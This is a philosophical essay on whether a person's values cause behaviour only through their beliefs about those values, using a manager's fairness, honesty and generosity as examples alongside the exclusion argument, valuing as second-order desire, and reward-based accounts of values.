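# Do an agent's values act only through its beliefs about them?

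## What does it mean to say that a value acts only through beliefs about it?

People often explain what someone did by naming a value, as in "she gave the money back because she is honest." Philosophers disagree about how such explanations work, and some doubt that values like honesty cause anything at all. A possible middle view is that a value does affect what a person does, but only through the person's belief that they have it.

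Suppose a client writes to congratulate a manager, Ruth, on the proposal that won her team a contract, and she answers that the pricing idea came from Tomas, a junior analyst. She might do this because she is fair, or because she believes she is fair and does what a fair manager would do. Both explanations could be true of Ruth, but sometimes only one applies. Some managers share credit because they are fair, without ever having asked themselves whether they are, while a manager who resents her staff might share it only because she is attached to a picture of herself as fair.

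The belief-only claim is that when fairness does explain what Ruth did, it does so by way of her belief:

```
Ruth's fairness  →  Ruth's belief that she is fair  →  Ruth credits Tomas
```

The claim is mostly about which arrows are missing from the diagram. No arrow runs directly from Ruth's fairness to the email, and none bypasses her belief, for instance through a flash of discomfort at reading praise meant for somebody else. In its general form, the claim also allows a value to act through other people's beliefs. If the staff think Ruth is fair, that may be why they bring her their complaints. For Ruth's own actions, though, the relevant belief is normally hers.

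A self-report is what a person or an AI system says about its own values. If values act only through beliefs about them, a self-report that sincerely and accurately conveys the speaker's beliefs includes everything those values contribute to the speaker's conduct. If values can also act in other ways, even a completely honest report of those beliefs can leave out part of what drives the speaker.

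### Fairness and what underlies it

The belief-only claim seems too strong at first, because surely Ruth can dislike seeing people overlooked, and act on that dislike, without having any opinion about her own character. A defender of the claim can accept this only by separating fairness from the dislike, which requires a distinction from the philosophy of mind.

In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block uses the example of a sleeping pill. To be soporific is to have some property that causes sleep. That property is the chemical structure of phenobarbital in one pill and of diazepam in another. Being soporific is a higher-order property (Block calls it "second-order") because a thing has it by having some other property that meets a condition. The chemical structure that meets the condition in a given pill is the realizer.

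Fairness seems to work the same way. A fair person has some set of desires, habits and feelings that leads them to give people their due, and that set can differ from person to person. Ruth hates to see anyone overlooked, while a colleague of hers may simply have grown up in a house where everyone kept accounts straight. Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, gives the similar example of Sam, who helps others for their own sake, even when it means a substantial sacrifice. A stable cluster of psychological capacities and states realizes Sam's compassion, and countless other clusters could have done so. Such properties can also rest on one another. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, quotes a passage in which Jaegwon Kim describes Socrates' goodness as resting on his honesty, generosity, courage and wisdom, which are all properties of the same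 man.

The defender can then say that Ruth's dislike of seeing people overlooked led to the email, and that her being fair, the further fact that she has some set of dislikes and habits of this kind, had no effect of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the general worry as the exclusion problem. If the realizer is enough to bring about the behaviour, it is hard to see what the higher-order property could add. The article also cites Block for the related worry that a property defined by its effects cannot also cause them. The belief-only claim accepts this doubt except for effects produced through a belief about the property.

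The dispute is therefore about causal relevance, or which features of a cause contribute to a given effect. In an example Block takes from Fred Dretske, a singer shatters a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The loudness and pitch of the sound are relevant to the shattering, but the meaning of the words is not. *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* (Beebee 2017) gives another example. John says hello to Jane in an unusually jaunty voice. She says hello back, as she always does, and is surprised. The jauntiness is causally relevant to her surprise but not to her reply, because if John had used his usual dour tone, she would have given the same reply without being surprised. The corresponding question about Ruth is whether her fairness is causally relevant, as the jauntiness is to Jane's surprise, or irrelevant, as it is to Jane's reply.

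### Three claims that sound alike

It is easy to slide between the belief-only claim and two neighbours, one weaker and one a good deal more radical.

| Claim | How it pictures Ruth |
|---|---|
| Some-belief claim: every effect of a value passes through some belief or other | fairness → a belief about anything, such as "the idea was Tomas's" → credit |
| Belief-only claim: every effect of a value passes through a belief about that very value | fairness → "I am fair" → credit |
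| Idleness claim: the value has no effect, since even a false belief would do the same work | "I am fair" → credit, with no arrow from fairness at all |

The some-belief claim is appealing mostly because deliberate action needs beliefs. Ruth could not have credited Tomas without believing that the idea was his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical pattern in which someone who wants a thing, believes that a certain act will get it, and judges that act best will, other things being equal, form the intention and act. But the beliefs in Ruth's case are about Tomas, the client and the email, not about her own character. There is plenty of evidence that conduct depends on ordinary beliefs like these, but that evidence does not support the belief-only claim.

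It does not fully support the some-belief claim either. In the pattern just given, the want is separate from the belief. Ruth's fairness might affect the email through what she wants, while her belief about Tomas only settles whom she should name. So even if an act requires a belief, a value's influence on the act may not pass entirely through a belief.

The more serious confusion is about the idleness claim. Suppose somebody gave an unfair manager a sincere but false belief that she is fair, and she then shared credit exactly as Ruth does. This would show that the belief leads to the act however the belief came about. It wouldn't show that Ruth's fairness did nothing, because it leaves open how Ruth came by her belief. If she believes she is fair because she is, then her fairness is among the causes of the email.

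### Why a mediated cause is still a cause

Zhong borrows a cleaner example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only through the tar it leaves in the lungs. Tar is then a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. Given the amount of tar, the chance of cancer is the same whether or not the tar came from cigarettes. A road worker who breathed in the same amount from hot asphalt would then run the same risk. Nobody would infer from this that smoking is harmless. Researchers who want to know whether smoking causes cancer must avoid holding the amount of tar constant, because doing so would hide the effect they are looking for.

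In such a case, philosophers and statisticians say that the tar *screens off* smoking from cancer. Once a doctor knows what is in the patient's lungs, learning whether the patient smoked gives no further information about the risk. If the belief-only claim is true, values should follow the same pattern. Once an observer knows whether Ruth believes she is fair, learning whether she actually is fair should not improve their guess about the email.

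The idleness claim can predict this pattern too. Suppose Ruth's parents told her every day how fair she was, and the same upbringing also made her fair. Her belief leads her to credit Tomas, while her fairness has no effect. Her belief still screens off her fairness from what she does. So a finding that belief screens off value, however solid, cannot by itself show whether the value is mediated or idle. The two cases differ only in whether her fairness causes her belief, which is the first arrow in the diagram.

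Sinclair (2011), in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism*, makes a closely related point in a footnote about injustice and political protest. The footnote considers the suspicion that explaining a protest by injustice is shorthand for a longer explanation about how the protesters perceived their situation. Sinclair replies first that injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice. This would be a non-doxastic case, meaning one where a property seems to have an effect although nobody has a belief about it. Sinclair's second reply is that even if perceptions always came in between, the injustice would still explain the protest as long as it helped to explain the perceptions. This second reply applies to Ruth almost unchanged.

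Ruth's fairness may have helped to produce her belief that she is fair, even if she would have believed it without being fair. Quite possibly she would have, since unfair people often think well of themselves. But Zhong describes a city with a projector set up to throw a hologram of a much-loved tree onto the square the instant anyone removes the real one. A visitor sees the real tree and believes that a tree is there. She would have believed the same thing without the tree, yet the tree explains her belief. Similarly, vanity might have led Ruth to believe she was fair if she had not been, but played no part because she was. The ease with which people form false beliefs about their values is therefore weaker evidence that those values are idle than it first appears, because it doesn't show what produced a particular belief.

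The same question also raises a difficulty for the belief-only claim. Zhong imagines a detective, Tracy, who observes a Mr. Brooks killing people for fun and concludes that he is evil. Zhong points out that his evil character can be causally relevant to her belief only if it was causally relevant to his behaviour. The same reasoning applies when people observe themselves. Suppose Ruth came to think of herself as fair by noticing, over some years, that she regularly gave other people credit. If her fairness led to those earlier acts, then it affected her conduct before she had any belief about it, and the belief-only claim is false. If only the underlying desires and habits led to them, then her fairness played no part in producing her belief, so the first arrow, from value to belief, disappears and only the idleness claim is left.

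The defender can reply that Ruth knows she is fair through some inner awareness of her own motives, which does not depend on watching what she does. This keeps the first arrow, but the defender must then explain why a higher-order property can affect a belief when it can affect nothing else, since the underlying desires and habits would seem to be enough to produce the awareness as well.

### Explanationists and their opponents

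Zhong calls those who think that moral facts or properties help to explain events "moral explanationists", among them Nicholas Sturgeon and Peter Railton, and those who deny it "moral anti-explanationists", among them Gilbert Harman and Robert Audi. The labels can be extended to higher-order properties in general, so that an explanationist about fairness holds that fairness explains events in its own right. (The theory of justified belief called explanationism is unrelated.) If Sinclair's second reply is right, someone who accepts the belief-only claim but still holds that fairness leads to beliefs about it is already some way towards the explanationist side. The idleness claim, by contrast, is clearly anti-explanationist.

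An anti-explanationist can still find ordinary explanations informative. Beebee argues that mental properties such as pain may well lack causal relevance, but that citing them is informative all the same. Saying that a man groaned because he was in pain rules out that he was acting in a play or trying to get sympathy. Similarly, saying that Ruth credited Tomas because she is fair rules out that she was following a company rule or wanted a favour from him. Sinclair accepts that moral explanations are sometimes good ones but denies that this is enough to show that moral properties exist. One explanation in that discussion, taken from Brad Majors, is that Jane gave someone money "because she is a good person". It has the same form as the explanation of Ruth's email, and a reader can find both helpful without having settled why they are.

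The claim that a person's values act only through that person's beliefs about them combines ideas from two debates. The debate over higher-order properties raises the doubt that fairness adds anything to the desires and habits that realize it. The debate over moral explanation raises the suspicion that people's beliefs about a moral feature explain what others say the feature itself explains. Combining these ideas and applying them to people's beliefs about themselves is a further step, and what Harman says about wrongness and Block says about sleeping pills is not enough to attribute that step to either of them.

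The step also changes the problem, because Ruth's belief is about herself. Harman's central example is an onlooker who sees children set fire to a cat and judges that it is wrong. That belief is about somebody else's act, just as Tracy's is about somebody else's character. Ruth may have evidence that no onlooker has, such as the discomfort she felt before she started typing, and she also has a motive to reach a flattering answer. Either difference could make an argument that works for onlookers and wrongness fail for Ruth and her fairness.

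## What are an agent's values, and are they themselves beliefs?

The belief-only claim assumes that a value and a belief about that value are different things, which some accounts of valuing make doubtful. If valuing honesty is just believing something, then valuing it moves people through a belief. The claim might then be true for an uninteresting reason, depending on what the belief is about.

Suppose Ruth, the manager who credited Tomas, finds that a mistake in her team's invoice led a client to pay too much. The client hasn't noticed, but she tells them because she values honesty. Valuing honesty is slightly different from being honest. A cashier may give correct change out of habit without caring much about honesty, and someone who cares a great deal about it may still lie when frightened. Philosophers have variously described valuing as a desire about one's own desires, a judgement,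 a desire and a judgement together, and a whole pattern of wanting, noticing and feeling.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt is mostly interested in what he calls second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

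Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and who both give in every time. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on, so giving in is a defeat only for the unwilling addict.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, and he later argued against using the same idea to explain valuing, as Sayre-McCord and Smith note in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*. David Lewis did use a similar idea. He held that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it desires the drug without valuing it. This view may need qualifying, since the doctor wants to want the drug but hardly values it. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) then defines a value as, roughly, anything we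 would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

A second-order desire is not a belief, and a person can have one without knowing it. Frankfurt allows that someone may want a thing while unaware of wanting it, or while falsely believing that they don't, and in a footnote he extends this to second-order desires. So Ruth could want to be moved by her urge to own up rather than by her dread of an awkward phone call, and could act on that desire, while thinking that she doesn't much care about owning up.

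On this account, Ruth's value is her second-order desire that her first-order urge win, and she needs no belief about that desire. A defender of the belief-only claim might point out that she can hardly want the urge to win unless she has some idea that she has it. That seems right, but this belief about herself is about the urge rather than the value.

### Judging something good

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are simply more desires. If a person's first-order desires conflict, adding second-order ones creates more competing desires without giving any of them special standing. Someone could be as indifferent to which of their second-order desires wins as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection, saying that when a person commits decisively to one desire, no further question about higher orders remains. Watson thinks this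 is arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider higher orders. If the commitment is what matters, he adds, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, which makes second-order desires largely unnecessary.

For Watson, valuing something means thinking it good, and thinking it good is itself a source of motivation. Many desires have other sources. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing it. Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that combine with factual beliefs to produce a judgement about what to do, all things considered, from their motivational system, which consists of whatever actually moves them. The two overlap a good deal, since to value something is partly to want it, but what moves a person can differ from what they judge best.

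On this account, values are at least very like beliefs, though not beliefs about oneself. Watson says that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that this question is about the actions, not about themselves. When Ruth asks what she ought to do about the invoice, she doesn't have to ask what she values.

Watson's account also excludes a lot from an agent's values. He describes a person brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who keeps an aversion to it even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. The aversion can move them and make them feel guilty, and they may express it in moral language. Watson denies that it is one of their values because it doesn't reflect their judgement. He can use the word that way, but if only considered judgements count as values, then many of the states most likely to move people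 without their knowledge don't count. This definition could make the belief-only claim look much easier to defend without showing that those states have any less effect.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium that includes Lewis's paper, Michael Smith asks how a judgement could move anyone. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs and to have a necessary connection with motivation, but motivation requires desire, and believing something is different from wanting something. Smith answers that the connection holds for people who are rational. Someone who judges an option desirable will want it to some degree, unless something like exhaustion or despair interferes. He quotes Michael Stocker on people so low that they see all the good to be done but have no will to do it.

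It is not obvious whether people still value something if they believe it is good but no longer desire it. Smith's book *The Moral Problem* defended a purely cognitive account, on which valuing is a kind of believing. Sayre-McCord and Smith reject that account. They hold that a person values something when they desire it and also believe that it is good, so a person left with only the belief no longer values it. They think the belief is just as necessary as the desire. Someone might have a desire and want it to be effective, yet think that one or both of these desires would disappear if she reflected properly. Sayre-McCord and Smith find it hard to believe that she values what she desires.

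On their account, then, valuing consists of a belief and a desire. It would consist entirely of belief if the desire could also be reduced to a belief. Lewis called a thesis of this sort "desire-as-belief", which holds that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it is good. He argued against it, and a simple version of his argument runs as follows.

Let A be the proposition that Ruth's firm opens a new office, and let G be the proposition that A is good. According to the thesis, how much Ruth desires A always equals the probability she gives to G. Assume also that learning that A is true would not change how much she desires it. Then learning A must not change the probability she gives to G either, which means that A and G are independent. Say that each has a probability of 1/2. Four possibilities are equally likely:

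| | G true | G false |
|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **A false** | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Now Ruth learns that at least one of the two propositions is true, which removes the bottom right cell. G is true in two of the three remaining cells, so its probability rises to 2/3. If she then learned A, only the top row would be left, and the probability of G would fall back to 1/2. The two propositions are no longer independent, so the thesis fails after an ordinary piece of learning.

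*Desire Expectation Invariance* drops the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. Versions of the thesis with only two levels of goodness still fail. With more levels, two related theses are consistent with standard decision theory, as long as the content of propositions about value is not fixed. Desire and belief can therefore be closely tied, but only under some special assumptions. Even then, the beliefs would be about the office or about honesty, not about what Ruth values.

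### "Honesty is good" and "I value honesty"

If either Watson or Sayre-McCord and Smith are right, Ruth's valuing honesty includes a belief or something close to one. It is then trivially true that a belief has a part in what she does. (It is a little misleading to say that her value acts *through* this belief, since the belief belongs to the value and is not a later step.) But the belief-only claim needs a different belief:

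```
What valuing includes:             "Honesty is good."     (about honesty)
What the belief-only claim needs:  "I value honesty."     (about Ruth)
```

A person can have either belief without the other. Ruth may think that honesty is good and want to be honest without ever having considered what she values. She may even believe, wrongly, that she tells clients the truth because it is good for business. A colleague may sincerely say that he values honesty but have no desire to be honest. On Sayre-McCord and Smith's account, that makes his belief false. Watson would also doubt it, since he thinks that if a person is never inclined to act on a supposed value, that is evidence that they don't have it. Psychologists have tried to measure how far people's professed values differ from those they act on.

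Sayre-McCord and Smith conclude that an agent can value things "without having any higher-order attitudes towards her own beliefs or desires". They note that many people with sexist or racist beliefs explain away what they say and do, and that some are convinced they have always believed in equality. Their sexist or racist beliefs can still be stable and shape how they see the world. On Sayre-McCord and Smith's view, a belief or desire is a person's own because it is stable under experience, information and reflection, whether or not the person recognises it. Another of their examples of someone whose conduct conflicts with his opinions is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape while thinking it wrong.

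The defender could reply that anyone who thinks honesty is good and wants to be honest will agree, if asked, that she values honesty. Most people probably would, but being ready to form a belief is not the same as having it. If Ruth first thinks "I value honesty" the next day, when a colleague asks her about the email, that thought didn't cause her to send it.

### What it is for honesty to be good

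The belief that honesty is good raises the question of what it is for honesty to be good. T. M. Scanlon's answer uses the same kind of property as the sleeping pill example, so it is easy to confuse with a claim about what people value.

Scanlon holds that to be good is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond to a thing favourably. He calls this a "purely formal, higher-order" property in a passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Resisting the Buck-Passing Account of Value*. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, gives the example of a chocolate bar that people have reasons to like because it is sweet and nourishing. The bar's goodness is just its having some properties that provide such reasons. Philosophers call this a buck-passing account because it passes the job of giving reasons from the bar's goodness to properties such as its sweetness.

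Ruth's case therefore involves two higher-order properties. One is honesty's property of being good, which depends on features such as allowing people to rely on each other. The other is Ruth's property of valuing honesty, which depends on her psychology. Honesty could be good in a firm where nobody valued it, and people sometimes value things that aren't good at all.

Scanlon also thinks that a thing's goodness gives no reasons beyond those that come from its other features. A reason, in Scanlon's sense, is a consideration that counts in favour of a response, whether or not it causes one. The sweetness of a chocolate bar, for example, is a reason to like it even if nobody ever tastes it. Scanlon's claim therefore doesn't settle whether a value has effects of its own.

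Väyrynen also points out that the negative thesis does not follow from the definition alone. A person may know that a thing has properties that give reasons to favour it without knowing which properties these are. Suppose a friend tells Ruth that a resort is good, and she books a room knowing nothing about its beaches or its hotel. The fact that the resort has some attractive features or other might be a reason for her to go, or it might only be evidence that there are reasons. Väyrynen shows that the definition is compatible with both possibilities.

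In either case, Ruth responds to the resort's goodness through a belief about that goodness. The belief-only picture fits this example very well because she has no contact with the beaches and the hotel until she arrives. But she does have contact with her own desires and feelings, which can affect her whether or not anyone has told her about them.

### Values as standing patterns

Scanlon's definition also causes trouble for W. D. Ross's view that to value something is to believe it is good. Scanlon defines being good as having features that give reasons for valuing, so each definition relies on the other. Suikkanen reports David Wiggins's opinion that such a circle can still be informative, but prefers an account of valuing that doesn't mention goodness.

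Suikkanen sketches an account of valuing as a pattern of attitudes and emotions. People who value something tend to want it when they lack it and to choose it over other things. They enjoy and cherish it when they have it and are sad when they lose it. It holds their attention. The details depend on what is valued. Valuing classical music might mean being disposed to listen with concentration, while valuing football involves watching in a less reflective and more physically active way. Suikkanen suspects that no list of conditions covers every case, and that instances of valuing may only resemble one another, as members of a family do.

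This account fits most naturally with the idea of a higher-order value. Ruth's valuing honesty might consist in wincing at misleading sentences, noticing when figures don't add up and warming to people who admit mistakes. A colleague's might consist mainly in dreading being caught in a lie and admiring people who never are. The belief "I value honesty" could be part of such a pattern, but it doesn't seem necessary.

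The belief-only claim is now substantive, and its defender can reply, as he did about fairness, that Ruth's wince led to the email and the pattern as a whole had no further effect. This reply helps him much less if Watson is right, because the judgement that honesty is good looks like an ordinary cause of action and is not a belief about what Ruth values.

A pattern of this kind need not be stored in any one place. Researchers who study decision-making often suppose that the brain represents how rewarding an outcome is and how much reward to expect from an action. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying values with these representations leaves something out, in both humans and other animals. tsvibt (2022), in *Descriptive vs specifiable values*, contrasts people with the textbook model of an agent, which searches for the action that will score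 highest on a utility function. That function is separate from the rest of the agent, so anybody who could rewrite it could redirect the agent. People have many built-in influences on their behaviour but no such separate function. Even in the textbook model, the utility function selects actions directly, and the agent needs beliefs about what its actions will lead to but none about the function itself.

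### Beliefs that help to make a value what it is

Charles Taylor thinks a value and the belief that might describe it are less separate than the discussion so far has assumed. His essay "Responsibility for Self", also in Watson's anthology, describes a man struggling with overeating who sees it as a matter of dignity and degradation. Somebody persuades him that it is really about cholesterol, early death and being able to climb stairs. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but no longer for the sake of his self-respect, and Taylor says that the desire itself has become a different one. The shame that went with it fades or turns into something else.

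Taylor calls such descriptions "articulations". They partly shape what they describe, yet they can be mistaken or self-deceiving, because they are meant to be faithful to a largely inarticulate sense of what matters. He also allows that some evaluations become fixed, so that a person keeps feeling guilty about something after honestly concluding that nothing is wrong with it.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) argues that people who wonder whether they believe something normally make up their minds by thinking about the subject itself, rather than by studying themselves for clues. If the same goes for values, Ruth will answer "Do you value honesty?" by thinking about honesty, and her answer may settle her attitude as well as report it. But her thinking about honesty, not the accompanying belief about herself, is what settles it.

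If Taylor is right, the diagram of the belief-only claim lacks an arrow, from the belief back to the value:

```
Ruth's belief about what she values  →  what Ruth values  →  what Ruth does
```

This makes the claim harder to test. If a psychologist changed people's beliefs about their values and their behavior also changed, the new beliefs might have changed the behavior directly, or they might have altered the values, which then changed the behavior. Taylor's view gives the belief-only claim little support, since the inarticulate sense of what matters comes first. The man was ashamed of his eating before anyone offered him a theory about it, and the shame may already have been keeping him away from the cake.

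### Learning about one's values from reward

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, start from the way people talk about discovering what they value. This suggests that people estimate their own values and revise those estimates, much as they do with anything else. But people don't seem able to learn what to value from facts about how the world is, so it is unclear what evidence they could be using. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence is the brain's own reward signals.

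Wentworth and Lorell compare this to watching a video of a computer-generated object, a "squirgle", that exists only in the video. A viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later, because the simplest way to describe the images is as many views of one object. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that the simplest description of their reward signals is that one consistent valuation produced them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical question and that the signals might not fit any such description.

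The comparison lets them distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Getting older or having children can alter a person's reward signals for years, and they count this as a change in values. Someone who thinks he wants power even at some cost to others, and then finds himself squeamish about stepping on people, may realise that he would have been just as squeamish all along. He has corrected a mistake about his values, which have not changed. They treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the screen, not as evidence of what the person values.

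This account is probably the most favourable of these to the belief-only claim. If people plan by consulting their estimates of what they value, then their values will act largely through beliefs about those values. But the squeamishness came before the corrected belief, and it could have stopped the man from stepping on anyone while he still thought he wouldn't mind. The earlier difficulty about how a value could lead to a belief also returns, because on this account a value is something like a summary of many reward signals, and those signals might be enough to produce the belief by themselves.

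Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain with AI safety in mind, objected to an earlier version of the proposal. He agrees that desires change as people learn and think. But learning *about* one's values implies that there is a fact that beliefs get closer to over time, and he doubts that there is one. Another reader's example, in the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, helps show why. A child whose friends have a puritan work ethic comes to feel good about dutiful work. With parents who encouraged puzzles, the same child might have come to love intellectual challenge instead. It would be odd to say that one upbringing gave the child a more accurate view of its values. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that the two upbringings produce different values, and that the child can still be right or wrong about whichever it ends up with. That answer seems fair, but accepting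 it means giving up the idea that all the changes along the way were discoveries.

In the same discussion, Byrnes makes a distinction close to the one between "honesty is good" and "I value honesty". He says people mostly think "capitalism is bad", not "I assess capitalism as bad", but they can also see their own pursuit of something as good or bad. If something seems good but pursuing it seems bad, they describe an unwelcome urge. If pursuing it also seems good, they say they want it and may count it among their values. For example, one person who takes a drug will say it is awesome, while another will say it hacks their reward system. Byrnes thinks both are possible ways of seeing oneself and that they lead to different behaviour, because only the person who welcomes the desire goes on to plan the next dose.

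If he is right, how people see themselves has effects of its own, as the belief-only claim requires. But the drug pulls on both of them, including the one who disowns it, whether or not they have decided what they value. His doubt about convergence is harder for both sides to accommodate. If there is no settled fact about what a person values, no belief about it can be correct, and it is unclear what it would mean to say that the value acts only through that belief.

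## Can a higher-order property cause anything unless someone notices it?

If there is a settled fact about what a person values, a defender of the belief-only claim still has to explain why it makes no difference until someone forms a belief about it. The usual reasons are the two general worries about higher-order properties: that the realizer alone is enough to produce the effect, and that a property can't cause the effects mentioned in its own definition.

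Both arguments bear on ordinary explanations. A burst pipe floods the flat below Ruth's, and she gives her neighbour £300 towards a new carpet. A friend says she gave the money because she is generous. Suppose Ruth's generosity consists mostly in distress at other people's troubles, while her equally generous brother enjoys giving things away.

### Is the realizer enough?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument starts with a case where one mental state seems to cause another, as when pain makes someone anxious. Block's *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* sets out the argument roughly as follows. The pain depends on one brain state and the anxiety on another, so the pain can cause the anxiety only by causing the brain state that the anxiety depends on. But the earlier brain state is already enough to cause the later one, and Kim concludes that the pain contributes nothing.

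```
pain                  - - - ? - - ->    anxiety
  |  (depends on)                         |  (depends on)
earlier brain state   ------------->    later brain state
```

If generosity takes the place of the pain, and Ruth's distress takes the place of the earlier brain state, the same reasoning suggests that her distress produced the gift and her generosity added nothing. Kim also applies it to a bullfighter's cape. If the red colour is enough to anger the bull, he asks, "what further causal work is left for provocativeness?" (Real bulls don't care about red, but the example works if one pretends that they do.) According to Shapiro (2011), the contrast between the cape's redness and its provocativeness goes back to Block (1990), in *Can the mind change the world?*

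The view that both properties are causes faces two objections. An effect sometimes has two sufficient causes, as when two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment. But as Beebee points out, this is nothing like what seems to happen when people act because of their mental states, and it would be odd if every action involved such a coincidence. Kim imagines a world without the earlier brain state but otherwise as much like ours as possible. If the pain were a sufficient cause in its own right, it would produce the later brain state there without any physical cause, which conflicts with the widely held assumption that physical events never need causes from outside physics.

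Kim's objection assumes that the pain would still occur in that world with no other brain state to support it. Block replies with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If the brothers had spent the previous ten years eating food made of different molecules of the same kinds, the strangling would have involved different molecules, and Abel would still have died. So the nearest world without the physical state that actually underlay a cause may be one where a very similar state underlies it, and nothing unphysical happens there. Block also thinks it is a mistake to treat causal work as a fixed quantity. If there are causal laws about pains as well as about brain cells, then each can be a sufficient cause of the same effect.

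A more basic complaint, made by Beakley (2002) in *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?*, is that philosophers who press the exclusion argument rarely make clear what they mean by causation. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit discuss the idea that a property is irrelevant if other properties "completely explain" the effect, but they don't define complete explanation, and Kim openly declines to define it. The definition matters because if two sets of properties could each completely explain an effect, each would make the other irrelevant.

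### If generosity is idle, so are beliefs

The exclusion argument also applies to more than generosity. Ruth's distress depends on her brain cells, which depend on molecules, which depend on smaller particles. If a realizer always takes over the effects of whatever it realizes, generosity loses its effects to distress, distress loses them to brain cells, and so on down. Block points out that physicists don't know whether there is a bottom level. If there isn't one, the argument seems to imply that nothing causes anything. A lawyer for a tobacco company could then say that it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. Block thinks this conclusion is absurd and that the principle behind it must be wrong.

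This is a particular problem for the belief-only claim, which requires beliefs to have effects. Neither Ruth's generosity nor her belief that she is generous is a basic physical property, and many of the philosophers who take pain to be a higher-order property think the same about belief. So if the exclusion argument rules out her generosity as a cause of the gift, it seems to rule out her belief too, and the claim allows her generosity to act only through that belief.

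Kim thinks that many physical properties are identical to arrangements of smaller parts, so they keep their effects. Water, for example, doesn't lose its effects to H2O, because water *is* H2O. He also thinks that words like "thought" refer to whatever physiological state plays a certain role, and that this state has effects. A defender of the belief-only claim could say that beliefs are identical to brain states in this way but values are not. They would need a separate argument for that difference, since the belief "I am generous" presumably takes different forms in different brains, just as generosity does.

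When a property has several realizers, Kim usually divides it into separate properties. He doubts, for instance, that a law about human pain would hold for Martians with differently wired brains. Block offers rigidity as a counterexample. Diamond and glass are both rigid despite having very different molecular structures. The same laws of motion apply to rigid bodies whatever they are made of, so rigidity seems to have effects of its own even though it has no single realizer.

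It isn't clear whether generosity is more like rigidity or more like Martian pain. Ruth's brother might give lavish birthday presents and fail to notice a neighbour in trouble, while Ruth does the opposite. If they differ in enough situations, it may be better to say they have different traits with the same name. The exclusion argument would then matter less, because Ruth's trait would just be her distress, and nobody denies that her distress had effects. There would also be no reason to think her distress had those effects only through her beliefs about herself.

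### Replies to the exclusion argument

Jackson and Pettit accept that realizers produce effects and higher-order properties don't, but they deny that this makes higher-order properties useless in explanations. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. A *process* explanation would describe the particular molecules that hit the glass hard enough to break it. But at that temperature, some molecules or other were almost certain to hit it that hard. Saying that the flask cracked because the water was so hot is a *program* explanation. The temperature ensures that something will crack the flask, much as a computer program ensures that suitable physical events will happen in the machine.

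A program explanation can give more information than a process explanation about what would have happened in other circumstances. Beebee repeats another of their examples, in which a conductor is annoyed because someone in the audience coughed. Fred was the one who coughed, but anyone's cough would have annoyed the conductor. Similarly, the friend's explanation suggests that Ruth would still have helped her neighbour if she had been generous in the way her brother is.

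Whether this answers the exclusion argument depends on whether an answer must show that higher-order properties cause things. In 1988 Jackson and Pettit said that programming properties could explain an effect without being "productive or efficacious". By 1990 they were calling these properties causally relevant, though not efficacious. Beebee thinks this later step is a mistake, and she notes that Jackson and Pettit at one point describe such a property as "perfectly inert". A program explanation can show that mentioning Ruth's generosity is informative, and others have used the idea to defend explanations that mention injustice. But such an explanation is compatible with the view that her generosity caused nothing.

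James Woodward, Christian List and Peter Menzies make a bolder reply. The exclusion argument is most persuasive if one thinks of causes as things that push, like billiard balls and bullets. These philosophers think of causes as things that make a difference. On Woodward's account, as summarised by a critic, Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, two features are causally related if, in some background circumstances, an ideal or "surgical" manipulation of one would change the other. List and Menzies use a similar test with two parts. The effect has to occur in relevantly similar cases where the property is present, and it has to be missing where the property is absent. Applied to Ruth, the test comes out like this:

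| Candidate cause | Does she give if it is present? | Does she give if it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Her generosity | Yes | No |
| Her distress | Yes | Yes, if she would have been generous in some other way; otherwise no |

If Ruth would still have been generous in some other way without her distress, then her generosity passes the test and her distress fails it, which is the reverse of Kim's verdict. If she would have been less generous, both pass. Her generosity makes a difference in either case, even if she has never thought of herself as generous.

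The more striking result, where the realizer fails the test, is more likely with brain states than with desires. A slightly different pattern of nerve cells firing would probably have left Ruth just as distressed, but few people have a second motive that would lead them to act the same way if the first were missing. For someone like Ruth, generosity and distress probably both make a difference. That is still enough to answer Kim, who thought only one of them could.

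### The dormitive virtue of opium

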